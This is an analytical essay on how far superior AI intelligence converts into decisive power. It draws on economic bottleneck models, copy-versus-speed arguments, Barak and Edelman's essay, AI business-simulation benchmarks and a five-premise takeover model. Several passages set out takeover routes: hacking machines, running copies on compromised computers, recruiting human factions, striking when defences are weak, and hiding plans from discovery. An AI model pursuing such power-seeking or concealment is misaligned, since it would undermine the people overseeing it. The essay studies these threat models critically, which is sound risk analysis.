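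They assume that the two sectors' outputs are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 (ρ of about −0.67). If physical output stays fixed, total output therefore levels off no matter how fast AI grows, which they call intelligence saturation. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an article for general readers, they compare it to batting in baseball. Even an infinitely intelligent batter would miss balls that are out of reach or too fast.

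Saturation follows from the assumption that ρ is negative, and nobody has measured ρ for these two sectors. Kording and Marinescu took their value from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles a physical input and labour resembles an intelligent one. When they set ρ to 0.25 instead, saturation disappears.

We also can't learn from the model how high the ceiling is, because that depends on ρ and on the weight given to the physical sector, which they set at 0.2 to illustrate wages rising and then falling. If both sectors start with an output of 1, their baseline values allow total output to rise about elevenfold. But they also try values of ρ from −1 to −0.1, and with the same weight, the ceiling ranges from 5 times the initial output to almost 10 million times.

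Their evidence for saturation is mostly indirect:

- At its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, information technology added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth.
- Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time. An American survey in late 2024 put the saving across the whole workforce at 1.4 per cent.
- A long study of children with IQs above 140 found that they did reasonably well in life but were not all highly successful. The study had tested and rejected two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low.

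These findings fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. Early chatbots may have saved little time because they made mistakes or because workers had not learned to use them. The study of gifted children compares people with one another, so it has the same weakness as other evidence from the human range.

Kording and Marinescu have better support for their claim that physical inputs will be the scarce ones. The price of having AI do a given task has been halving roughly every six months, while the capital used in the US economy grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024.

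### Bottlenecks in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones takes up Amodei's phrase and tries to quantify it for scientific research. He treats a research project as a large set of tasks, some of which machines can do. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to progress as fast as possible. The result depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how good they are at them, and a bottleneck parameter θ, which plays the same role as ρ.

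At θ = −1, research output is the harmonic mean of the output on each task, which depends heavily on the slowest ones. A car that covers half its journey at 30 miles an hour and the other half instantly still averages only 60. If machines account for a share s of research spending and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s)^((1 − θ)/θ)

About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. With s at one third and θ at −1, infinite machine intelligence makes progress 2.25 times as fast. This estimate is too high, because much of that third pays for microscopes, buildings and electricity. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, progress is 1.44 times as fast.

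Progress can speed up far more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The table shows the most that infinitely good machines could speed up progress, again with s = 1/3 and θ = −1.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

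A tenfold increase, which is Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI, therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however intelligent the machines are. He expects the effect of AI to differ between fields. Pure mathematics consists almost entirely of thinking, so superintelligence could speed it up enormously, whereas drug development requires a lot of experimentation. Faster progress in a few fields may do little for the whole economy, because the slow fields hold back the rest.

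Jones bases θ = −1 on an earlier study he co-wrote, which found a median of about −1 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But that study compared teams of different people, so it shows how far a strong researcher can make up for a weak one. A brilliant machine might be better or worse at making up for a shortage of equipment. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

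*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a very different conclusion from similar data because it assumes that ρ is zero. It starts from an estimate that labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending, close to Jones's two thirds. On these assumptions, a hundredfold increase in cognitive labour multiplies research effort, which has no ceiling, by 25. To find out which assumption about ρ is right, we need to see how people change their mix of inputs when prices change, because spending shares at one moment are compatible with both.

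*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. But leading models also grew, so experiments on models of nearly that size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was about zero, which would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

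Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training. Still, the same companies over the same years can appear to face a severe bottleneck or none, depending on how we define the scarce input.

### Obtaining more of the scarce input

All these ceilings depend on something staying fixed, usually physical inputs or a budget. That assumption is reasonable for predicting what the whole economy can produce next year, but an actor seeking power can try to obtain more of whatever it lacks.

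When intelligence gets cheaper, a firm with a fixed budget can shift spending to physical inputs. Under the CES function with ρ at −1, a firm that spends $1 on physical inputs and $1 on intelligence, each priced at $1 per unit, has an output ceiling of 2. If intelligence becomes free, the firm can spend both dollars on physical inputs, which raises the ceiling to 4.

The more intelligence an actor has, the more it gains from physical inputs. With 100 units of intelligence and one of physical inputs, doubling the intelligence raises output by 0.5 per cent, while doubling the physical inputs raises it by 98 per cent. An AI in this position would do best to use its intelligence to get more physical inputs. It could sell software and rent factories with the proceeds, persuade people to work for it, or break into the computers that control existing machines. If each hundredfold rise in intelligence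 brought a tenfold rise in physical inputs, output at 100 units of intelligence would be 18 instead of 1.98, and it would keep growing without limit as intelligence increased.

A reader of Kording and Marinescu's article raised the same objection. Intelligence could design robots and the factories that make them, and their model seems to leave this out.

Sceptics can reply that construction takes time. Kording and Marinescu report that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. An AI that needed three such factories in sequence, each equipping the next, would wait more than six years. The average price of an industrial robot has also fallen slowly, from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025 after adjusting for inflation, and the decline is slowing.

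Some inputs are also hard to steal. Smith's example in Noahpinion is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Making them depends on many small techniques spread among Zeiss's employees, who may not be aware of all of them, so there is no blueprint for a hacker to copy. Smith thinks AI could eventually learn such techniques by recording everything workers do, but this would require access to a factory and its staff, and an AI might find it easier to buy the mirrors.

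Experiments cause similar delays. Imagine a drug that takes ten years to develop, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for results. An AI that thought instantly would reduce the total to six years. If it also chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, the drug would take three. But better judgement can't remove all the waiting, because some experiments have to follow one another, and a trial that measures five-year survival has to run for at least five years.

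These delays matter most in a short conflict, which both sides would have to fight with existing factories and weapons. They would limit an AI much less if it had a decade to trade and build without opposition.

### Bottlenecks that weaken

The share of tasks that only people can do changes over time, and the ease of substitution may change too. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, as when engineers test a design by simulation instead of building a prototype.

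*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a model of AI research. Tasks are still complements, but each 1 per cent improvement in technology reduces the share that only humans can do by a constant percentage. Under Jones's formula with θ at −1, each halving of that share quadruples the maximum rate of progress. Progress would still have a maximum rate at any given moment, but that maximum would keep rising. The model does not fully account for the computing power that experiments use, so a shortage of computing power could still slow progress.

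The past offers some support for both sides. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) examined American economic growth task by task. They found that the productivity of capital had risen at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. But the tasks that have not been automated hold back growth, so the gains arrive gradually.

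How gradually depends largely on robots. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade. It interprets Charles Jones's model as implying that this will not happen until the 2040s or later, a difference that probably explains almost all of their disagreement about growth. If very capable AI arrives well before such robots, it will depend on people for most physical work, and they could refuse to do it.

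### Rivals with the same bottleneck

An 82 per cent rise in output could be decisive in a contest, even though economists have good reason to call it modest if it takes a tenfold rise in intelligence. If two sides have one unit of physical inputs each, but one has ten units of intelligence and the other has one, their outputs are 1.82 and 1 when ρ is −1. If each side puts its whole output into a contest with a steepness of 3, the more intelligent side wins 86 per cent of the time. If output buys equally good troops who fight under Lanchester's square law, that side wins with 84 per cent of its army left. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the general point in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that arguments from diminishing returns tend to ignore how much a small advantage in intelligence can achieve, and that resources can be added.

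The ceiling still helps a rival with far more resources. If ρ is −1 and physical inputs are fixed, intelligence can at most double an AI's output, so the multiplier a in the contest formulas cannot exceed 2. An AI with one thousandth of its opponents' resources needs a multiplier of 1,000 for even odds, which it could just reach with unlimited intelligence if ρ were −0.1. The value of ρ may therefore hardly matter between equal powers, but it could decide the outcome for an AI that starts with almost nothing and can't obtain more.

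Faster economic growth is also a slow way to overtake a rival. Jones notes that raising annual growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent would make people about 50 times richer in 150 years. At the old rate they would be about 15 times richer. But if just one of two equally large countries achieved this, its economy would be only 8 per cent bigger than the other's after ten years.

Bottlenecks can also make an attacker's job easier. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because damaging a single link can do great harm. His example is someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the CES function with ρ at −1 and both inputs at 1, multiplying one input by ten raises output by 82 per cent, and cutting it to a tenth lowers output by 82 per cent. With ρ at 0.5, the same cut lowers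 output by only 57 per cent.

An AI that could add little to an economy's output might therefore still be able to cripple the economy. Doing so would not give the AI control, and an attack on the power grid could shut down the data centres it runs on.

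## Single minds, many copies, and people who also have AI

The calculations so far treat an AI's intelligence as a single quantity. But an AI can improve by thinking better, thinking faster or running as more copies, and the returns to each can differ. Bostrom calls these forms quality, speed and collective superintelligence. An AI's lead over its opponents also depends on whether they use AI themselves.

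### Quality, speed and number of copies

Let q be the quality of an AI's thinking, s its speed and n the number of copies. The outcome is f(q, s, n), and the marginal return to each input is the gain from increasing it while the other two stay the same.

Copies help most when a job splits into independent parts. If a share b of the work consists of steps that each depend on the one before, n copies finish the job

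1 / (b + (1 − b)/n)

times as fast as one.

| Job | 100 copies | One copy at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking 10,000 contracts for errors | 100 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
| A design in which a tenth of the work must follow in order | 9 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
| A calculation in which every step depends on the last | No faster | 100 times as fast |
| Waiting for a crop to grow | No faster | No faster |

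A fast mind can replace many copies in any job that consists only of thinking, because it can do their work one part at a time, though the reverse isn't always true. But copies make an AI harder to shut down, because an opponent has to find all of them.

Yudkowsky suggests a rough test of where faster thinking would help. If a laboratory closes at night so its researchers can sleep, their thinking must limit its progress more than its instruments do. Astronomers, by contrast, book every minute of telescope time, so thinking twice as fast would not help them.

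How far extra copies can make up for lower quality depends on the problem. If each copy has a chance p of solving it, the attempts are independent, and we can recognise a correct answer, then n copies succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 per cent, 100 copies succeed 63 per cent of the time. When p is one in a million, 100 copies succeed 0.01 per cent of the time, and it would take about 10,000 copies to match a single better mind with a 1 per cent chance.

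Studies of IQ mostly concern the quality of minds. They compare single minds that run at roughly the same speed, so we could not predict what a thousand copies or a thousandfold increase in speed would add from even a perfect estimate of what 15 extra IQ points add. Studies of large companies or scientific fields concern the number of minds, but people take decades to train and have to explain their ideas to one another, whereas a copy of an AI starts with everything the original knows.

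A copy also starts with the original's blind spots. If 10,001 people are each right 51 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the voters are copies that all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 51 per cent of the time.

### Kasparov versus the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov began a game of chess over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four players aged 14 to 19 recommended moves, and an experienced grandmaster provided commentary. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

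Yudkowsky inferred that more minds are a poor substitute for a better one. Five thousand people, whose brains together had very roughly 10¹⁸ connections between neurons, had lost to one person whose brain had 10¹⁴. The World Team played far better than its best members could have alone, but its members could share their thoughts only through words. A team of AIs could have copied the best player's skill into every member.

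He sees the same weakness in science. The number of scientists grew enormously during the twentieth century, yet he thinks the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If this is because discoveries have to build on one another in order, copies of an AI will face the same limit. If the cause is human, such as established scientists resisting new ideas until they retire, copies might avoid it.

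Yudkowsky later noted in a correction that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's public discussion during the game, while the team could not see his analysis. Yudkowsky accepts that this "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". Kasparov was also not quite a single mind, because he consulted two advisers.

The course of the game weakens the inference further. Later computer analysis showed that the position was a draw until the World Team's losing 54th move. The group came within one mistake of drawing with the world's top-rated player, so it scaled better than the loss alone suggests. Much of the credit belongs to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who combined other people's suggestions into a shared tree of analysis. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Anatoly Karpov had easily won a similar game in 1996, when voters had less help.

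Krush therefore helped a great deal, while one more ordinary voter would have added almost nothing. The game is better evidence about how to organise a crowd of mostly weak players than about what 5,000 copies of a strong player could do.

### Comparing an AI with people who use AI

The World Team also used chess programs. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that people in a conflict with an AI would likewise use every tool they had, including other AI systems. They grant that AI may become far better than today's humans in many fields, but argue that to take control, it would have to be more powerful than future humans who have AI to help them.

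When people also have AI tools, the baseline for measuring an AI's advantage rises, which can greatly reduce that advantage. Suppose an AI with one thousandth of its opponents' resources has a multiplier a of 1,000 against unaided people, which gives it an even chance of winning. If tools make people's own resources 200 times as effective, the AI's multiplier falls to 5. In a contest with a steepness of 1, its chance of winning falls to 0.5 per cent, although the AI is no less capable.

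Barak and Edelman's argument has three further steps:

1. Some work produces things that people can judge on their merits soon after they are finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. AI systems that have only short-term goals can do this work.
2. Leading a company or a country is different, because nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until it has played out over years. Over such periods events become so unpredictable that even a very sophisticated planner does little better than simple rules of thumb.
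3. An AI that makes long-term plans would therefore have little advantage over human leaders who use short-term AI.

They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

Chess offers some support for comparing AI with people who use it. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and an engine used to beat engines playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer added anything. But a person who follows the advice of an equally good engine is still as strong as the engine. People can keep up this way only if their AI is nearly as good as the opponent's and they can trust it.

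Critics doubt that people could rely on AI to contain other AI, because the systems guarding them might have goals of their own and change sides. Other readers argued that trust could instead favour the human side, since people might refuse to deal with an independent AI but cooperate with a human leader who used one.

The claim about long horizons is weaker than it looks, because an AI might be able to forecast further ahead than people can. In the simple model of chaos used earlier for weather, errors double every two days, and a person's forecast might remain useful for 12 days. An AI that measured the starting conditions about 1,000 times as precisely could forecast for 32 days. Neither could usefully forecast day 40, as Barak and Edelman argue, but only the AI could forecast the period between days 12 and 32, which people would call the unpredictable long term. To show that AI has no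 advantage in long-term strategy, we would need to know that such strategy depends on forecasts further ahead than even the AI could make.

An AI might not need long plans to gain power. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which consists of short tasks with checkable results. A critic pointed out that an AI could gain power just by continuing to do whatever it was best at, such as breaking into computers and using them to run more copies of itself. Barak and Edelman's best answer is that people could use their own short-term AI to make computers harder to attack, for example by proving that software has no security flaws.

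They also doubt that AI could make another leap in quality like the one from apes to humans. They base this on a result from computer science, that a computer past a fairly low threshold of complexity can run any program, given enough time and memory. They suggest that people, with language and writing, have passed a similar threshold, so humanity's achievements depend on its total resources rather than any one person's cleverness.

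But time is not a factor in that result. In principle, 5,000 people could run a chess engine by hand. If each did one operation a second, without sleeping or making an error, they would need 23 days to do what a computer running ten billion operations a second does in one second. The World Team had two days for each pair of moves.

### The evidence about leaders

Barak and Edelman support their claim about leadership with the cognitive scores of Swedish men, taken from army entrance tests.

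| Occupation | Score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

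Leaders score lower than doctors, although they make longer-term decisions and most earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

This does not follow, because companies choose leaders for many qualities at once. Suppose a job depends equally on 20 unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence, and goes to the best person in every 10,000. The people chosen would average only about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, close to the figure for heads of large companies, even though the returns to intelligence never diminish. But the example only partly supports the critics, because someone average in the other 19 traits would have to be about 18 standard deviations above average in intelligence to do the job equally well.

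Another reply is that earnings keep rising with measured ability. One reader recalled data in which each additional standard deviation added about the same amount to expected income, even near the top. If so, returns have not run out within the human range, although whether the increase is constant depends on how the IQ scale is spaced. The Swedish table points the same way, since the heads of larger companies have both higher scores and higher pay than the heads of smaller ones. However, income is an imperfect measure of how well someone leads.

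Edelman, posting on LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay and that good evidence was very hard to find. He added that even if more intelligence would make a chief executive better, advice from short-term AI might provide the same benefit. This claim is the most worth testing, but data on Swedish executives who worked without AI can't be used to test it.

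### AI agents on long tasks

AI systems have become much better at long tasks since 2022. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR found that GPT-3.5 could complete software tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks that took three hours. By July 2026, AI could complete some programming tasks that would take a person a week, though not the hardest ones in a new benchmark (Clark 2026, *Import AI 466*).

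These tasks take many hours but are mostly short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, because the finished program either works or does not. METR (2026) cautions that the tasks it uses to measure time horizons are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration.

Running a simulated business comes closer to leadership. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, using demand data for nearly 99,000 real products. The agents had to choose products, set prices and manage cash, and they often learned about refunds and bad reviews long after the decisions that caused them. Three people who had never run an online shop played the same simulation.

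| Operator | Average final net assets in yuan |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced people | 217,610 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with the Hermes framework | 59,460 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the Hermes framework | 52,930 |
| Simple fixed rules | 24,480 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with a minimal framework | 20,660 |

The best AI ended with 27 per cent of what the people made. Three people are a small sample, but the gap is wide. The gap fits the prediction that AI would be weaker at running a business than at engineering. The same model made almost three times as much when the researchers gave it software for planning and memory, so we need to say whether "the AI" means the model alone or the model with its tools.

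However, the results do not fit the proposed explanation. If long horizons made skill nearly useless, skilled human operators should have done about as well as simple rules, but the humans made almost nine times as much.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulated 500 days of a software start-up that began with $1 million. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than that in their best runs, and a policy of fixed rules beat every model. This may not be evidence for rules of thumb, because a more skilled manager might have beaten the rules here too, as the people running the online shop did.

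Some newer models have since beaten a set of fixed rules in a different simulation. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in one market for 500 days. GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average and GPT-5.6 Sol gained $98,000, while the fixed rules lost $47,000. Five of the eight models did worse than the rules.

Yan and colleagues also measured how each model affected its competitors. When Sol replaced the fixed rules at one company, the other seven together made an average of $221,000 less, whereas they made $350,000 more when Astra replaced the rules. These averages come from only three simulated economies, but they show that two agents with similar profits can have opposite effects on their rivals. Sol's result may be more worrying for questions of power.

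AI can do better at strategy where it can practise. Straka and Schmid, in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that reached first place among more than 5,000 players of an online war game in which players must plan far ahead and can't see everything their opponents do. The need for long-term planning and the presence of hidden information are therefore not enough to keep people ahead of AI. But the agent learned by playing against itself, and a head of government can't practise for a real war by fighting it repeatedly.

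AI has also beaten people in a tournament of strategic foresight, according to the University of Michigan's business school. Felipe Csaszar, one of the researchers, stops short of comparing this to Deep Blue's victory, because strategy has no recognised world champion for AI to beat.

None of these tests pits an AI against people who are using AI, which is the contest Barak and Edelman consider relevant. The agents were also no better than inexperienced shopkeepers at long-term management, so their results can't show how much a far better manager would gain.

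### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post from early 2025, proposes a milestone that avoids some of these difficulties. It calls an AI agent "strategically superhuman" if it is "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". The skills include predicting what people will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and gaining resources over several years while adjusting plans as circumstances change. The post associates these skills with leading executives, military officers and statesmen.

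The post argues that AI agents will not threaten human survival before they reach roughly the level of human strategists, but that the danger is likely to follow soon afterwards. An agent could reach this level through better thinking, faster thinking, more copies of itself, or a mixture of these. It would not need to match people at everything. For example, an AI that couldn't solve a Rubik's Cube with robotic hands could pay someone to do it.

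One commenter objected that if people use AI to improve their own strategy, the best human groups will become harder to beat, and AI might never pass them however powerful it became. The post's author agreed that this was possible, but expected AI agents to be able to adopt most of the improvements people made. Brain-computer implants might be an exception, because they would improve only the people who had them.

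Another reader imagined a brilliant agent on a laptop with almost no money. The author replied that such an agent would not qualify, because the definition concerns what an agent can do in its actual situation, with the resources it has. The milestone therefore measures the outcome, f(x), rather than intelligence, x. It is useful as a warning threshold, but it can't be used to tell how much of an agent's success came from its intelligence and how much from its money or access.

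Passing the milestone would not guarantee control of the world, either. If ten equally strong groups united against an AI twice as strong as any one of them, the AI would have a 17 per cent chance of winning in a contest with a steepness of 1, and less than 1 per cent with a steepness of 3. The AI would do much better if it persuaded some of the groups to join it, and the definition requires it to excel at persuasion, among other skills.

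## Which measure bears on decisive power

An AI could be better at strategy than every group of people and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because it also needs the means to win and to keep what it has won. A full argument that an AI could gain decisive power has five premises:

1. The AI is better at strategy than every rival group, including groups that use AI.
2. Better strategy multiplies the effect of the AI's resources.
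3. The multiplied resources match the opposition's, either at once or after a period of growth.
4. The contest is steep enough for a lead to make victory nearly certain.
5. The victory lasts, and opponents cannot prevent it by deterrence or by destroying what the two sides are fighting over.

Each premise needs its own measure.

| Premise | Measure | What we need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A comparison with the best rival groups | Who does better from the same position with the same means |
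| 2 | An exchange rate | How many of the opposition's units one of the AI's units can match |
| 3 | Starting share, and absolute payoff over time | What the AI controls now and how fast it can add to it |
| 4 | A contest success function | How sharply a lead raises the chance of winning |
| 5 | None of these | Whether rivals can catch up, retaliate or wreck the prize |

Premises 2 and 3 can partly make up for each other, because an AI with a larger multiplier needs fewer resources. As Benthall sets it out, Bostrom's argument goes from a sufficient lead in intelligence to a decisive advantage without stating premises 2 to 4.

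Narayanan and Kapoor object to that step in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Intelligence is not the property at stake," they write, proposing instead to study power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They are right that the two differ, so evidence for premise 1 is not enough. But the distinction doesn't show that intelligence brings little power. They attribute what is special about human intelligence partly to our use of tools, which an AI can also use.

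### Better strategy than every rival group

One reason to doubt premise 1, given in Grace's 2022 counterarguments for AI Impacts, is that strategy may have little room for improvement. Plans much more complicated than today's might fail because the world is too uncertain, and people soon learn to resist new tricks, as they do with advertising.

Second, people will have AI tools, and an independent AI may have little advantage over a person with an equally capable tool. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic probably saves money on groceries, because other shoppers don't bother to take out a calculator. But everyone uses a calculator for a large investment, so the same talent helps little there. If Grace is right, an AI's advantage would be largest in fast exchanges, such as an attack on a computer network, and smallest in the slow, important decisions that settle many political struggles.

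Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that an AI doesn't need headroom in most tasks, only enough to become better at taking over the world than people are at defending it. They also expect competition to keep making AI more capable. For example, if one party has an AI that can win elections against human campaigners, the other party will want one that can beat it. However, they treat it as obvious that there is enough headroom for a takeover and don't try to estimate it.

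A reader of their reply pointed out that the defenders improve as well. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than one with a sword and shield, but still can't take over even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. Similarly, an AI that could take over the world of 2022 might not be able to take over the world as it is when that AI is built.

No public test yet shows that premise 1 is true. AI has roughly matched the best human forecasters, but it ran a simulated shop much worse than beginners did.

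### From better strategy to a multiplier

Grace argues that a person's power depends mostly on society and only slightly on their own intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as any human would not get technology twice as good. At best it would earn more and buy a larger share of the technology available to everyone. Even that depends on whether people employ it, listen to it and let it own property. If these social factors matter most, the multiplier in premise 2 could be close to 1, or below 1 for an AI that nobody trusts.

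Grace offers several comparisons in support. Elephants do not rule gnats, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Corporations pursue goals that no individual could achieve, and they seek power, but they have not taken control of humanity. Anyone who argues that AI will take over should explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to corporations.

Jenner and Treutlein argue that corporations can't increase their abilities as far as AI can. Each corporation employs a small part of humanity, and its employees only partly share its goals. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. That would leave them at least as well placed to compete as a simple comparison of individual intelligence suggests.

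The comparisons between people are harder to interpret. People often reply that all humans are nearly equal in ability, so we cannot learn from their careers what a much larger gap would do. Grace doubts this, because the best and worst chess players differ by about 2,000 Elo points, while the gap between random and amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. On those figures the human range is not tiny, but premise 2 concerns abilities above those of the best humans.

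Neither side has an estimate of the multiplier for real conflict. Handicap games provide one for chess and Go, but nobody has run a similar test for conflict. The multiplier surely also varies with the resource. For example, an AI might get a hundred times as much as people do from a computer, but nothing from a tank brigade that refuses its orders.

### Starting resources and growth

Premise 3 concerns the resources an AI has for its intelligence to multiply. Grace imagines that Charlotte is more intelligent than David but he controls more resources, and sees no general reason why Charlotte should end up with the larger share. An AI has a further handicap because its owners don't need to pay it. If they keep the proceeds, it could work brilliantly for ten years without gaining any resources.

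In Katja Grace's reading guide, Christiano similarly argues that a small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its lead is large enough to make up for its small size. Such a group usually sells or leases the technology, which then spreads. Grace adds that a lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power.

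Others in the discussion replied that an AI need not outproduce the whole world, because it might only have to overcome certain armies, or it could steal what others produce. Christiano answered that theft works only if the AI is better at stealing than everyone else is at stopping it. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start stealing theirs.

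He took more seriously the possibility of a sudden change in which resources matter. If the capacity for AI research abruptly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He considered this unlikely, since the change would also have to take people by surprise.

Without such a shock, the AI has to grow. Suppose it has one ten-thousandth of the opposition's resources and a multiplier of 100. Its effective strength is then one hundredth of theirs, so it reaches even odds when its resources, relative to theirs, have grown a hundredfold. If R is the AI's resources, S the opposition's, a the multiplier and g the difference between their growth rates, the time this takes is

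T = ln(S / (aR)) / g

The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the AI needs 4.6 years if it outgrows its rivals by 100 per cent a year, and 46 years if it outgrows them by 10 per cent. These are continuous rates, so at 100 per cent its relative resources multiply by about 2.7 each year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Years at 100% a year | Years at 10% a year |
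|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 46 |
| Multiplier of 1,000 | 2.3 | 23 |
| Multiplier of 10 | 6.9 | 69 |
| People's own tools reduce the multiplier by 5% a year | 4.8 | 92 |
| 99% chance of winning required, steepness 3 | 6.1 | 61 |
| 99% chance of winning required, steepness 1 | 9.2 | 92 |

The growth rate matters most. Doubling the growth lead halves the wait for even odds, whereas doubling the multiplier shortens it by only 0.7 years in the fast case and 7 years in the slow one. If growth is fast, raising the multiplier from 10 to 1,000 shortens the wait by less than five years. Different growth rates can change the wait by decades, even with the multiplier fixed at 100. The exception is a multiplier of 10,000 or more, which gives the AI at least even odds from the start.

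A growth lead of 100 per cent is possible for a young company, but no large economy has ever grown that fast. The AI in the example would still be small at the end, with 1 per cent of the opposition's resources, so national growth rates don't rule out the fast case. To have a 99 per cent chance with a steepness of 1, the AI would need about as many resources as the opposition, and it is much harder to imagine it growing that fast until it reached that size.

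The AI would also achieve the hundredfold increase at once, without growth, if just under 1 per cent of the opposition's resources changed sides.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the usual historical example. One participant in the discussion under Grace's guide argued that they were not a fluke, because Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spanish spread diseases to which they were immune, and that local rebels joined them in large numbers. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and be in charge when the war ended.

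That answer is reasonable, but it turns the conquests into evidence for premise 3. They show how quickly a small force can acquire resources by recruiting its enemy's enemies, not that each Spaniard was a match for thousands. Two successes are also a selective sample. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived.

### Choosing the moment to fight

Even a very large lead can leave the result uncertain, which is the main difficulty for premise 4. In a contest with a steepness of 1, a side with ten times its opponent's effective strength still loses one time in eleven.

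The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. One commenter on the reading guide suggested that the country could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Since nobody can settle whether a monopoly on nuclear weapons was decisive, we should be slow to assume that other technological leads are.

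Defenders of premise 4 can reply that an AI may choose when and where the conflict begins. Suppose an AI and its opponents are equally strong on average, but the opponents' defences are twice as strong as usual half the time and half as strong as usual the other half. With a steepness of 3, an AI that has to fight at a random moment wins 11 per cent of the time against the stronger defences and 89 per cent against the weaker ones, or 50 per cent overall. An AI that waits for a weak moment wins 89 per cent of the time. If it instead doubled its resources and fought at a random moment, it would win only 74 per cent of the time.

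An AI could also choose where to act, starting with the country or computer network where it has the greatest advantage and using what it gains there against the next. Contest formulas that assume a single battle on a fixed date will therefore underestimate a patient attacker that can recognise when its opponent is weak.

Waiting is risky if the AI has to hide. Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering its plans and stopping it. The AI in the growth example would have a 62 per cent chance of lasting the 4.6 years it needs in the fast case, but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 46 years. An AI that grows openly, by doing work people want, avoids this problem but makes itself an obvious target for regulation or confiscation. People can also choose when to act, and their task is easier than the AI's while it still runs on computers they control.

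### Whether a lead lasts

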